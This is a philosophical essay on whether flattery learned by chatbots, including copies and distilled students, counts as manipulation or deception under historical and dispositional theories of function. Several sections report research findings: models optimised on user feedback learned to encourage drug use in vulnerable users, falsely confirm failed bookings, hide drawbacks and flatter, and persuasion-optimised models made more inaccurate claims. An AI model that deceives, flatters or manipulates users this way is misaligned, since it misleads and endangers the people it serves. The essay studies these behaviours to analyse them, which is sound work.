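# Historical and dispositional accounts of function for copied and distilled AI models

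## How behaviour can be manipulative without an intention

Manipulation is a form of influence between rational persuasion and coercion, and most people regard it as morally suspect. In familiar cases, whether influence is manipulative depends on the manipulator's intentions. A fraudster's message to a parent in the name of a distressed child is manipulative because the fraudster means to trick the parent. Software is a harder case, because a recommender system or a chatbot can influence people in much the same way although nobody intended that particular influence. Several philosophers have argued that behaviour can also be manipulative because of its function, meaning what it is there to do as opposed to what it merely happens to do. Whether this applies to a given AI model depends on what gives a thing its function. Some theories derive functions from past selection and others from present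 tendencies. The two kinds of theory usually agree about an ordinary heart, but they can disagree about AI models, which developers can duplicate as files or train to imitate one another.

Suppose a company trains a chatbot with a reward that rises the longer users keep talking to it. Flattery keeps people talking, so the chatbot learns to tell users that their business plans are brilliant and their poems are moving. Another company then trains its own chatbot to imitate a large number of these answers. This company wants a competent product and has no view about flattery, and how long users stay plays no part in its training. Its chatbot still flatters users in nearly the same words. Do both chatbots manipulate their users, or only the one that was rewarded for keeping them talking?

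Both chatbots are language models, and how a language model responds depends on its architecture and its weights, the numbers it learns in training. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs and receives rewards for them, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. In supervised learning, the developers supply outputs that they treat as correct, and the procedure adjusts the weights until the model's outputs come close to them. The original chatbot in the example, the teacher, got its flattery from reinforcement learning. The later one, the student, got it from distillation, which is training a model to imitate the outputs of another. Copying a model involves no training. Anyone who duplicates the file of weights has a second model that responds as the original does.

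### Effects, accidents, functions and malfunctions

The teacher's flattery has many effects. It lengthens conversations, pleases some users, embarrasses others and uses up computing time. Only some of these effects could be its function. The standard illustration is the heart, which pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Artiga and Paternotte (2017) write in *Deception* that only the pumping explains why the heart exists today, so pumping is its function and the noise is just an effect.

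An accident is an effect that has nothing to do with why the behaviour is there. If the teacher happens to call a user by a pet name that her late father used, she may stay online all night because of it. The teacher has then influenced her powerfully, but by accident. A malfunction presupposes a function. A heart that stops still has the function of pumping blood. Likewise, if the teacher's flattery is there to keep users, and it praises a man so extravagantly that he closes the window in disgust, the flattery has malfunctioned. If the flattery had no function, his leaving would be just another effect.

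The transcript may show none of these differences. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, points out that the sentence "you promised to give it to me!" can be part of a guilt trip or of a harmless conversation, and doubts that anyone could tell the two apart without considering the motive or the origin of the words. The teacher and the student are an extreme case of this difficulty, because their words are almost the same but have different origins.

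### Why leave intention out

Much current work still includes intention in the definition of manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines harmful manipulation as influencing people's decisions by "deliberately circumventing or depreciating their capacity to reason". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* omits "deliberately" and describes manipulation as influencing someone in order to achieve a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding. It adds that researchers disagree about how to separate manipulation from legitimate influence.

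A person who uses a chatbot to write scam messages manipulates deliberately, but "deliberately" is a poor description of the teacher's flattery. The engineers wanted long conversations and may never have thought about praise, and it is disputed whether the model itself intends anything. In *The Ethics of Generative AI*, Klenk (2025) writes that one question generative AI makes pressing is how to evaluate influence that arises from an interaction when no identifiable human intention accounts for it.

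Klenk's 2024 article gives two counterexamples to accounts that define manipulation by an intention to trick. In the first, a website owner runs an automated test that shows different designs to different visitors and then installs whichever sells most. The winning design may contain a "roach motel", which makes a subscription tiresome to cancel. The owner wanted sales and never meant to trick anyone, but visitors face the same trap as they would if someone had designed it to trick them. In the second, the system itself is the source of the influence, with no intention behind it or only an obscure one. On accounts that require an intention to trick, neither case counts as manipulation.

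In *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson (2024) imagine an engineer at Instagram who builds an algorithm to show people what interests them, and who measures interest by viewing time and clicks. After some training, the algorithm shows American users videos that urge insurrection, alongside advertisements for guns. Some viewers sympathise and others watch in horrified fascination. The engineer foresaw none of this. It seems natural to say that at least the horrified viewers were manipulated, even though no human manipulated them.

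*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) separates intent from incentive. Under its definitions, a system has an intent when we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. It has an incentive to behave in some way when that behaviour raises the reward it receives in training. The teacher plainly had an incentive to flatter, but it is hard to tell from outside whether it plans its compliments. Accounts based on function let us judge the flattery without answering that question.

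### Influence that is there to work

Klenk's indifference view defines manipulation as influence that is aimed at a goal but whose form is not explained by an aim of revealing reasons to the person. The first condition rules out purely accidental influence. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, uses "revealing reasons" to mean showing people why they have reason to do, believe, want or feel something. A manipulator may plan with great care, but is indifferent to whether the method shows anyone a reason, so long as it works.

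Neither part of the indifference view's definition of manipulation requires a mind. Klenk allows that animals, automated systems and even simple artefacts have goals in a functional sense. His *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024) identifies the aim of YouTube's recommender system as engagement, because that is what the system optimises for. The "watch next" suggestion is there to keep the viewer watching. If its function does not include revealing reasons, the suggestion is manipulative on this view, whatever YouTube's engineers intended.

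The teacher fits this description. It calls a business plan brilliant because praise kept people talking during training. The plan's merits did not affect the reward, so the praise cannot have the function of informing the user about them. The praise may still be true if the plan is excellent, but the teacher would have said much the same about a bad plan.

Pepp and her co-authors give an account with a similar structure but describe the influence differently. They hold that behaviour is manipulative if it tends to influence people in ways that bypass their rational decision-making and if this tendency partly explains why the behaviour is present. Showing the insurrection videos qualifies because the algorithm shows them partly for their power to make people watch more than they would rationally have chosen to.

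The two views differ on a case that Klenk takes from the philosopher Moti Gorin. A politician gives voters sound arguments, but only because she thinks they will win her the election. The indifference view counts her as a manipulator. If manipulation has to bypass reason, it is hard to call her one, since her voters are reasoning well. Klenk also has other objections to the bypassing criterion: people accept testimony without conscious deliberation and nobody calls that manipulation, whereas peer pressure and charm can manipulate people who are thinking clearly. The indifference view avoids both problems, but it risks counting innocent influence as manipulation, because much of that influence also has some purpose other than revealing reasons.

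### Deception as a function

Researchers studying animal deception turned to the idea of function earlier, because fireflies deceive but presumably have no intentions. Artiga and Paternotte define a deceptive state by two conditions. It must have the function of causing misinformation, or of preventing someone from acquiring a piece of information, and it must actually lead to misinformation. The second condition excludes failed attempts, because a person who is not taken in has not been deceived.

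Above all, the definition has to separate deception from error. Tufted capuchin monkeys give alarm calls when they see a predator, and sometimes one misinforms the others because it has mistaken something harmless for a predator. Artiga and Paternotte argue that this is not deception, because such calls exist in the population due to the many occasions when there was a predator. Biologists commonly draw the line instead by requiring that the deceiver benefit and the victim lose. Artiga and Paternotte reject that requirement, since a white lie can benefit the person who hears it and leave the person who tells it worse off. On their account, the teacher's flattery could therefore be deceptive even if it cheers users up and does them no harm.

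Krstić applied the approach to people in *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* (2024), where he argues that human behaviour is deceptive if and only if its function is to mislead. He distinguishes a behaviour's function from its benefit. A predatory female firefly of the genus *Photuris* imitates the mating flash of another genus and eats the males it attracts. The flash's function is to mislead the males, which brings her the benefit of food. Krstić thinks that people, too, often behave in ways that function to mislead without intending to mislead anyone. Women in Renaissance Venice used belladonna to widen their pupils because wide pupils looked beautiful. On one explanation, they looked beautiful because pupils widen with sexual interest. If that is right, the drops worked by creating a false impression of sexual interest, without the women knowing it. Krstić calls such behaviour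 deceptive but not deceitful, and reserves "deceitful" for people who intend to mislead.

The same analysis applies to the teacher. The benefit is longer conversations, and when flattery produces them, it does so by giving users too high an opinion of their work. But some users may know that the chatbot praises everyone and come back because the praise feels pleasant. They have no false belief about the poem, so they are not deceived, though on the indifference view the flattery may still be manipulative.

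### Two conditions that are easy to run together

On all these accounts, behaviour is manipulative only if something gives it the function of influencing people and the influence is of the objectionable kind. A fire alarm has the function of influencing people, but it does not manipulate them, because the noise gives them a good reason to leave the building. Pepp and her colleagues describe the reverse case, in which the influence is of the objectionable kind but the function is missing. Daniel, three months sober, sees a stranger at dinner who looks like the former partner he used to drink with, and he is overcome by a desire to get drunk. The stranger's face has bypassed his reason as thoroughly as any advertisement could, but the stranger has not manipulated him, because the stranger's looks do not have the function of affecting him.

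Philosophers of manipulation have mostly argued about whether manipulative influence must bypass reason, mislead, or merely be indifferent to reasons. The teacher and student models hardly differ in these respects, since they give the same responses to the same sort of people. Any difference between them lies in whether the flattery has a function and where that function comes from. Artiga and Paternotte tie functions to history, while Klenk's wording leaves more room for other accounts of function.

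His definition depends on what "explained by" means. On one reading, the historical one, the flattery is explained by how it got into the model. The teacher learned to flatter because its training rewarded keeping users, and concern for their reasons played no part. The student learned to flatter through a procedure that made its outputs resemble a set of examples. Concern for users' reasons played no part there either, so the student meets the test for indifference. But influencing users also made no difference at any step of that procedure. If the history stops at the student's own training, its flattery is indifferent to reasons but does not obviously aim at anything.

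The historical reading has an awkward consequence if it counts only the student's own training. Suppose developers rewarded a different teacher for giving users good reasons, and a student learned to imitate that teacher through training that rewarded only resemblance. The student's excellent explanations would then be no more "explained by" the aim of revealing reasons than the flattery was. To avoid this result, one has to count the teacher's training as part of the explanation, which means doing the same in the flattery case.

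The other reading of the phrase is counterfactual. Klenk suggests comparing what the system produced with what it would have produced if the aim had been to reveal reasons to this user in this situation. A discrepancy is a sign of indifference. Both chatbots called the business plan brilliant, whereas an adviser who wanted the user to see its strengths and weaknesses would have mentioned that it has no customers. Because the comparison uses only outputs, it applies equally to the teacher and the student, and an auditor could carry it out without knowing how either model was made.

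Klenk offers this as a first idea for detecting indifference, but it cannot serve as a definition. Gorin's politician gives exactly the arguments that a sincere candidate would have given, so there is no discrepancy to find, yet Klenk counts her as indifferent. To detect her indifference, we have to ask whether she would keep to sound arguments if they stopped winning votes. The corresponding question for the chatbots is what would happen if flattery drove users away. If it had done so during training, the teacher would not have learned to flatter, and the student would have changed only because its teacher's answers would have been different. But if users' tastes change tomorrow and nobody retrains the models, both will go on flattering. The answer depends on whether we vary the facts at the time of training or the facts now, so the dispute over whether the past or the present matters arises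 again within the counterfactual reading.

### The objection that too much counts as manipulation

Pepp and her colleagues report that few philosophers have pursued accounts of manipulation without intention, because of cases like the stranger at Daniel's dinner. If manipulation is just influence that bypasses reason, then faces, smells and the weather constantly manipulate people. An account without intention can avoid this result by excluding accidental influence. The insurrection videos are on the screen partly because of what they do to viewers, whereas the shape of the stranger's face has nothing to do with Daniel. Klenk excludes accidents by requiring a goal, and Artiga and Paternotte exclude them by requiring a function. This seems to answer the objection as it stands, because intention is not the only thing that can distinguish accidental influence from other influence.

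Excluding accidents does not address another worry. Klenk warns that on his view generative AI may be "necessarily manipulative", which would erase the boundary between its legitimate and illegitimate uses. Suppose that a chatbot has learned to give whatever answers users approve of, and someone asks it when the next bus leaves. It answers correctly, and this is no accident. But if approval fully explains the answer, then the aim of revealing reasons does not explain it, and the answer counts as manipulative on Klenk's view.

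The indifference view could be narrowed in three ways. The first is to require that the behaviour have the function of influencing people, not merely of producing likely or acceptable text. The second is to let the aim of revealing reasons be one part of the explanation, so that an answer does not count as manipulative if its accuracy contributed to the reward. The third is to adopt the stricter condition of Pepp and her colleagues that the influence must bypass reason, but then Gorin's politician would not count as manipulative. The first is the most attractive because it keeps what is distinctive about the indifference view, but it makes whether a model's behaviour is manipulative depend heavily on what gives that behaviour a function.

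Accounts of deception have a similar problem of breadth. Krstić accepts that a middle-aged television presenter who wears make-up to look younger engages in deception, even if it has never occurred to him that he misleads anyone. Some readers will accept this result, while others will reject the theory because of it. A broad definition may be easier to defend for machines than for people. Tarsney argues in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards against deception and manipulation than people ordinarily apply to one another.

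Other philosophers would bring back a mental requirement, or something close to one. Dung (2025), in *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, holds that a system capable of deception must at least be able to produce false beliefs in others to achieve its own goals. Thormann (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, objects that definitions based on observable behaviour do not consistently distinguish deception from error, and that they give researchers no internal markers to look for. The first objection works against definitions that mention only what a model does. It is weaker against definitions that mention function, because on a historical theory two models can behave identically while only one has the function of misleading. The second objection is harder to answer, because an engineer can know that a habit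 has a certain function without knowing where in the network to find it.

### Why the source of the function matters

These disagreements about function matter little for the teacher model. Its flattery spread through training because it kept users, and it still tends to keep them, so its function is to keep users under both a historical theory and a theory of present tendencies.

Historical and dispositional accounts of function disagree about a student model that acquired its flattery by distillation from another model. Artiga and Paternotte discuss a similar imagined case, in which a sudden mutation makes part of an animal population start misusing an existing signal all at once. This misleads others, perhaps to the mutants' advantage. Artiga and Paternotte deny that this is deception, since its effect did not cause the new behaviour to spread, and they liken it to "a collective error".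 They reject "forward-looking" accounts, which make deception depend on what the behaviour is likely to bring about from now on. If the student's flattery is like the mutation, it misleads people by mistake, however regularly it does so. But the comparison is inexact, because the mutants' misuse of the signal had no history of selection, whereas the student's flattery came from a model in which flattery had been selected for its effect on users.

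Artiga and Paternotte hold that function can come from intention as well as selection. A screwdriver is for driving screws because somebody intended it for that, even if nobody ever uses it. In the example, the company behind the student had no wish for a product that flatters. If it had chosen the teacher's answers for that reason, its intention could have supplied the function that the student's training did not.

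Carroll and colleagues note that language models can learn manipulative behaviour by imitating human text that contains it. They also note that incentives are not strictly necessary for manipulation, since even a system with random weights could, with extremely low probability, behave in a maximally manipulative way. Anyone who accepts that description is judging behaviour by what it does, and will see no reason to deny that a distilled student model's behaviour is manipulative. But someone who objects that the random system merely produces words that happen to work on people is already using the system's history to judge its behaviour.

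Even if the student does not behave manipulatively, its users may still have grounds for complaint. Klenk, in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, separates manipulating from being manipulated and argues that a belief counts as manipulated when an injustice explains how it came about. Othello could complain of Iago's scheme even if his belief that Desdemona was unfaithful had been true. Klenk thinks that technology can put people in Othello's position whether or not it has agency. Still, whether the student itself behaves manipulatively affects what an auditor should look for. On etiological theories, a trait's function is the effect that explains, through past selection, why the trait exists or persists, so the auditor needs the training records, possibly including those of another company. If functions come from present tendencies instead, the auditor depends less on those records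 and needs to observe what the flattery does to users.

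## Function from history: the etiological theory and training by reward

The current etiological theory goes back to a 1973 article by the philosopher Larry Wright. He proposed that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. Hearts are there because they pump blood, and blood is pumped because hearts are there. The formula also fits the teacher, the chatbot whose developers rewarded it for keeping users talking. Its flattery is there because it keeps users talking, and they keep talking as a result of the flattery. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits Wright with reorienting the debate and sees much of the later literature as a refinement of his idea, even where its writers deny this.

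In 1976 Christopher Boorse replied with a counterexample about a leaking gas hose. The gas poisons anyone who tries to mend the hose, so the leak persists. The leak is there because it poisons people, and the poisoning results from the leak, which is all that Wright's formula requires. Yet poisoning people is not the leak's function, since we would not say that the leak had malfunctioned if someone in a gas mask mended the hose.

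Many etiological theorists exclude the hose by requiring selection, which means that a thing must have done better than alternatives because of its effects, not merely persisted through them. Buller (1998), in *Etiological Theories of Function*, requires that the trait be hereditary, that it have varied, and that its bearers have done better than the bearers of other variants in the same environment, at least partly because of the trait. To show why the environment must be the same, Buller imagines one person lifting a chair while another fails to lift an identical chair that is bolted to the floor. The results differ because of the bolts, not because of anyone's strength. Boorse's leak fails the test because there was only one hose and it had no descendants.

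Buller thinks that requiring variation is too strict. He would still grant a function to a hereditary trait that helps produce sperm or eggs, even if no mutation ever gave rise to an alternative. His weaker theory, which also excludes the hose, requires only that the trait be hereditary and that it contributed to the fitness of the organism's ancestors.

Defining function by selection alone still includes some effects that biologists do not regard as functions. In the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, the segregation distorter gene disrupts the development of sperm that lack it. A male with one copy passes it to nearly all his offspring, while a male with two copies is sterile or dies young. The gene survives because it disrupts sperm production, but nobody says that this is its function. To exclude such cases, Buller reports, Godfrey-Smith proposed in 1994 that the trait must also contribute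 to the fitness of the larger system that contains it. The teacher's flattery passes the equivalent test because it raised the reward of the model as a whole. Whether it benefited users is irrelevant to this test, since they are not the system that contains it.

### What "because" means

The philosopher of biology Garson uses zebra stripes to show how an effect can help explain the thing that produces it. On the leading theory, the stripes deter biting flies. A living zebra's stripes cannot have caused themselves by deterring flies. But the stripes of earlier zebras deterred flies, and those zebras left more offspring than zebras without stripes, which helps explain why there are striped zebras now.

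*In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) defines an item's proper function by its history. Roughly, the first clause of the definition gives an item the proper function F if it originated as a reproduction (such as a copy, or a copy of a copy) of earlier items that actually performed F, due in part to the properties reproduced, and if it exists because of those performances. A second clause covers items made by a device that has its own function, which may be the right description of a student model.

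Millikan specifies that by "because" she means "causally historically because". The earlier items must have actually done F, and their doing it must be among the causes of the present item. A capacity for F that was never exercised would have caused nothing. For the teacher, the relevant events are past conversations in which praise kept someone talking, a reward followed, and the training procedure adjusted the weights.

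Wright uses "because" differently, and Millikan denies that her theory overlaps with his at all. Wright held that "X is there because it does Z" does not reduce to "X is there because things like X have done Z in the past". On his view, X might be there now because it is true now that X's do Z. Millikan objects that he never explains how a truth about the present could cause something else to be the case at present. The two readings could give different answers about the teacher. If users grew tired of praise tomorrow, flattery would no longer keep them, but it would still be in the model because it once did.

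Boorse and others objected that functions cannot depend on evolutionary history, because William Harvey discovered the function of the heart long before anybody knew about natural selection. Millikan replies that this would be a good objection to an account of what people mean by "function", but that hers is a theoretical definition, like the chemist's definition of water as H₂O. People could recognise water without knowing any chemistry. Likewise, on this theory, a user who has never heard of reinforcement learning can be right that a chatbot praises her to keep her online, because its training history makes her claim true.

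### Malfunction

Millikan's main argument for basing function on history is that a thing can have a function it cannot perform. A defective can opener may be unable to open cans, but it is still a can opener. If functions were present capacities, opening cans would not be its function, and its inability to open them would not be a failure.

Millikan argues that saying a defective can opener belongs to a type whose typical members open cans doesn't explain what makes it a member of that type. Resemblance isn't enough, since a piece of driftwood may closely resemble an oar without being one. Typical members also don't always succeed. For example, most mating displays of some species may fail to attract a mate, but they are still mating displays.

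These cases pose no problem for a historical theory. Garson points out that a trait's function depends on its history, while its ability to perform that function depends on its current dispositions. Suppose the teacher's flattery kept only one in ten of the users who were about to leave, and plain answers kept even fewer. Training would have favoured flattery, and the function of flattery would be to keep users, even though it usually failed to do so.

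When Garson calls functions normative, he means only that a thing with a function can fail to perform it, not that the function is good. If the teacher model's habit of flattery breaks down and the model tells a man the truth about his poem, the habit has malfunctioned, even if the truth helps him.

### From natural selection to learning

A chatbot does not have ancestors in the way a zebra does. Millikan says that her definition covers learned behaviours as well as organs, but many versions of the theory apply only to things that reproduce. Garson regards this restriction as arbitrary because, he argues, retention explains why a trait is there, and allows for malfunction, just as well as reproduction does. Neurons do not reproduce, for example, but some last longer than others because of what they do. Similarly, an infant may find that a piercing cry brings its father more reliably than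 a softer one, and the piercing cry becomes a habit. Garson's generalised selected effects theory gives a trait the function of doing whatever led it to be reproduced more, or to last longer, than its rivals in the same population.

Critics replied that the theory gives functions to rocks. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones because of their hardness, but hardness does not have the function of resisting erosion. Garson first answered that the rocks are not a population, because they do not affect one another's chances of lasting. Critics then offered the example of rocks in a tumbler, which do affect one another's chances. Garson's revised definition requires members of a population to be of the same type and to affect one another's prospects through their use of common resources. This excludes the rocks in the tumbler, which damage one another but do not use up any resources.

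A chatbot's possible answers seem to satisfy this condition, though this is not obvious. The best candidate for a common resource is the opportunity to reply. A user's message gets one answer, so whenever the teacher flatters, it does not give the plain answer it might have given. The infant's cries compete in the same way, since it can utter only one at a time. Garson must think that this competition is enough to make the cries a population, and if it is, the teacher's possible answers seem to form one too.

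Shea gives a disjunctive account of function, as Butlin (2022) explains in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*. Natural selection and learning from feedback can each make a feature stable because of its effects, and either can give the feature a function. Shea includes learning because, like natural selection, it produces complex systems that bring about outcomes robustly. The leak in the hose involves neither process. Shea's account is less unified than Garson's, but it applies more directly to the teacher, because nobody has to decide whether the teacher's answers form a population.

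Both accounts allow a trait to acquire functions from more than one process, and these functions can conflict. Garson's example is the brain's reward system, which evolved to make us pursue things like food and sex but can acquire, through learning, the function of making us pursue cocaine instead. He doesn't think this counts against his theory. Developers often train a chatbot on several rewards, so its habits could also have conflicting functions.

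### Five elements of a process that creates norms

Butlin identifies five elements that natural selection and learning share. The teacher model's training has a counterpart for each.

| Element | In natural selection | In the teacher's training |
|---|---|---|
| An entity with features that persist or change | A population and the traits of its members | The network, with its weights and habits |
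| An environment | The habitat | The users, or whatever stands in for them |
| Inputs from the environment | The conditions that face a new generation | Users' messages |
| Outputs that affect the environment | What organisms do, given their traits | The chatbot's answers |
| Feedback that decides which features persist | The number of offspring | The reward for keeping users talking |

A feature's function is whatever effect caused the process to stabilise it. In the teacher, flattery became stable because it kept users talking and so brought in reward. Butlin also attributes a function to AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier trained on labelled pictures rather than by reward, but he denies that training a system to imitate a reinforcement learner makes it an agent.

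In his view, a system has goals only if it also learns from how its outputs affect what happens next, and adjusts itself to gain more reward over a whole episode. A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best does not qualify, because its choices never change the situation it faces. If the teacher's developers scored each answer separately, the flattery could have the function of keeping users even if the teacher had no goal in this sense. If they rewarded whole conversations, and the teacher learned to praise early so that users would trust it later, it might have a goal too. Klenk's indifference view requires a goal only in a looser, functional sense, so it could apply to both versions of the teacher.

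### One training step in numbers

A small calculation makes the comparison with natural selection more exact. Suppose that the teacher can answer a certain request either with flattery or plainly. Let p be the probability of one kind of answer and r the reward for it. On a simple rule, each training step changes the probability by

p × (r − average r)

where the average takes in both kinds of answer, weighted by how often the teacher gives them. An answer that earns more than the average becomes more likely, and one that earns less becomes less likely. Biologists use an equation of the same form, the replicator equation, to describe how a type spreads through a population when its fitness is above average.

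Suppose the teacher flatters with probability 0.2 and receives a reward of 1.0 for it, while it answers plainly with probability 0.8 and receives 0.5. The average reward is 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. The change for flattery is 0.2 × (1.0 − 0.6) = 0.08, so one full step raises its probability from 0.2 to 0.28. The probability of a plain answer falls to 0.72. If the rewards stay the same, two further steps raise the probability of flattery to about 0.38 and then to about 0.50.

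If both kinds of answer earn 0.5, the average is also 0.5, so the difference between each reward and the average is zero and training changes nothing. Training also changes nothing if the teacher already flatters every time, because the average reward is then the reward for flattery. The first case lacks a difference in success and the second lacks variation, both of which are on Buller's list of conditions for selection. If a model flattered everybody before this training began, the reward would not explain any of its flattery.

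The update is idealised. Real training procedures estimate rewards from a sample of answers, take much smaller steps, and change the weights instead of setting probabilities directly. Every answer depends on many of the same weights, so a reward for praising poems may also make the teacher praise business plans.

### Whether gradient descent is selection

Training usually adjusts a model's weights by gradient descent, which calculates which small change would most improve the score and then makes that change. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that this is a form of artificial selection, because weight settings that reduce error persist much as traits that increase fitness do. They acknowledge that mutations are random, whereas gradient descent changes the weights in the direction of improvement. They think this difference doesn't matter, because both processes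 optimise something and so provide a standard of normal and abnormal performance.

That reply overlooks that, on theories like Millikan's and Garson's, functions come from what earlier items actually did. A procedure could move weights towards a target without any earlier output having had the relevant effect. But reinforcement learning is an easier case than gradient descent in general, because the teacher has to produce an answer before it can receive a reward. The teacher samples its answers at random, so variation among them is undirected in reinforcement learning too, although the adjustment to the weights that follows is directed.

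Another difference is that natural selection works on many organisms, whereas training by reward works on one network. Here too, the network's answers can be treated as the competitors. When developers sample several answers to the same message and compare the rewards, they keep differences between users from affecting the comparison. If the teacher instead flattered only cheerful users, who would have stayed anyway, and answered gloomy ones plainly, a higher reward for flattery would be due to the users rather than the flattery.

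Reward, like selection, also has side effects. Buller notes that polar bears' coats are warm and heavy, so selection that favoured warm coats also favoured heavy ones. There was selection *for* warmth but only selection *of* weight, because it was the warmth that helped the bears. If flattering answers also tend to be long, training may make the teacher more flattering and more long-winded. To find out which habit has the function of keeping users, one would have to find out which one kept them, for instance by comparing long and short answers that contain equal praise.

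With these qualifications, it seems right to count reward training as selection under the etiological theory. It has variants, a common environment in which they earn different rewards, and a mechanism that retains the more successful ones because of their effects. Someone who thinks selection requires literal copying and descent will disagree, but would then have to explain why the infant's cry has no function either, or find another source for that function.

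### Habits that user feedback produced

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, created such a history under controlled conditions. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Other language models played users who talked to it and gave its answers the equivalent of a thumbs up or a thumbs down. These conversations began from 128,000 different starting points. The researchers trained the model on the ratings, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped improving.

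The model was trained on four kinds of conversation, and its behavior changed within a few cycles. In one, users told a therapy chatbot about urges such as taking drugs and approved of answers that encouraged them, and the model learned to encourage the drug use. In another, the chatbot tried to book a ticket with a tool that failed. Users disliked hearing about errors, and the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. With users who were wondering whether to try something harmful, it learned to leave out the drawbacks, and in conversations about politics it learned to agree with extreme opinions. Larger models from another family, Gemma-2, showed the same pattern.

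For an etiological theorist, the comparison before and after training is good evidence of function. The original model hardly ever did most of these things, and the new habits arose because they won approval. The false booking confirmations won approval by making users believe something untrue. On Artiga and Paternotte's account, they are deceptive because causing that false belief explains their presence.

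In the therapy conversations, Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the users vulnerable, meaning they would approve of harmful encouragement, and gave the model background information with hints about which users these were. The model learned to encourage the vulnerable users and to give everyone else appropriate advice. Both habits have the same kind of history, because the good advice also persisted by winning approval. On Klenk's view, the good advice therefore risks counting as manipulative too, like the correct answer about the next bus.

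Adding conventional safety training did little to prevent the harmful habits, even when it made up 75% of the data. When another model filtered out bad conversations before training, the booking assistant stopped lying about its success but learned to talk users out of booking. A trained therapy chatbot that was asked to reason in writing before answering almost always justified its harmful answers by appealing to the user's well-being. Williams and colleagues caution that such reasoning may not reflect how the model arrives at its answers. On the etiological theory, the function comes from the ratings, so it does not depend on this reasoning.

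No person took part in the experiment, which makes it an odd case for a theory that relies on actual past effects. The earlier answers influenced only language models, so if Millikan's first clause applies strictly, one could say that the function of the lies is to please simulated users. It seems more natural to describe the function more generally, as winning the approval of whoever the model is talking to, but the training history does not require that description. The absence of real users also limits what the results show about ordinary products, although Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority of users who reward bad answers would be enough to cause trouble.

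Something similar seems to have happened with real users in April 2025. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later because it had made the model markedly more sycophantic. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added, among other changes, a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This diagnosis is plausible, but OpenAI had changed several things at once, and no controlled comparison supports it. If it is correct, part of the model's flattery had the same sort of history as the teacher's.

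### Models optimised to persuade

In the largest experiments on the subject, the researchers intended the models to persuade from the start. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes studies of 76,977 British adults in which language models argued for positions on 707 political issues. The researchers measured how far participants' opinions moved on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with people who had no such conversation.

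In one method, a second model learned from 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the participant saw only the one predicted to change their mind most. This made two open Llama models 2.32 points more persuasive on average. The smaller one went from about 6 points to about 9, which made it as persuasive as a much larger commercial model, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.63 points on average, perhaps because their drafts differed less from one another.

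The ranking selects replies by their predicted effect, but it does not change the chatbot's weights. Each reply is shown because it is expected to persuade, yet the model would write as before if the ranking were switched off. Any function the ranking confers therefore belongs to the combined system, and an auditor who examined only the Llama weights would miss it.

The other method did change the weights. Hackenburg and colleagues picked about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first study and trained the models to imitate them. Choosing conversations for their success and then reproducing their features comes close to what Millikan's first clause describes. Yet the gain was 0.26 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Having the right history for a function evidently does not guarantee better performance. The case is complicated, though, because the researchers also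 instructed every model to persuade, and that purpose could give even the unmodified models a function.

The studies also provide a real case that resembles the polar bear's coat. Ranking replies by predicted persuasiveness made the Llama models pack in more factual claims, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 points. To test whether the false claims helped to persuade people or merely came along with the larger number of claims, the researchers told one model to use fabricated information. It made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, they also found no sign that false claims persuaded people after they controlled for the total number of claims. This suggests that there was selection for dense information but only selection of inaccuracy. If so, the extra falsehoods do not have the function of persuading anyone. However, fabrication on instruction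 may work differently from the errors that optimisation encourages.

Finally, Hackenburg and colleagues compared the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o. They assumed that the two were the same size and differed only in the training OpenAI added after the initial phase. The later version was 3.50 points more persuasive, and the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.53 points lower. If OpenAI rewarded answers for winning people over, then on the etiological theory the added persuasiveness has the function of influencing people. If OpenAI rewarded something else that happens to persuade, such as detail, the added persuasiveness is a side effect. The experiment measured the two versions' effects on people's opinions, and only OpenAI's training records could show which history is true.

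## Function from present tendency: the propensity theory

If functions come from present tendencies, we can find out whether GPT-4o's added persuasiveness has a function without seeing OpenAI's training records. The best-known theory of this kind is the propensity theory, which Bigelow and Pargetter (1987) set out in *Functions*. A propensity is a disposition that produces its effect with some probability, like a worn tyre's tendency to burst. On their view, a trait has a function when it gives a creature a propensity that improves the creature's chances of survival, whether or not the trait ever helped an ancestor.

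Bigelow and Pargetter start from the puzzle that a thing can have a function it never performs. A bee's sting is for stinging, but most bees never use theirs, and an event that never happens cannot explain anything about the sting. Etiological theories avoid the puzzle by appealing to past uses of stings. Bigelow and Pargetter appeal to the disposition that the sting gives the bee now, which the bee has even if nothing ever triggers it.

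### The comparison with fitness

The propensity theory models function on the concept of fitness. Fitness is usually understood as a disposition to survive and reproduce in a given environment, not a record of having done so. Mitchell (1995), in *Function, Fitness and Disposition*, gives the example of identical twins who are equally fit although one happens to die before having any offspring. As a disposition, fitness can explain survival, just as a vase's fragility can explain why it broke. This is the usual reply to some critics of Darwin, who objected that "the survival of the fittest" is an empty phrase because the fittest are simply those that survive.

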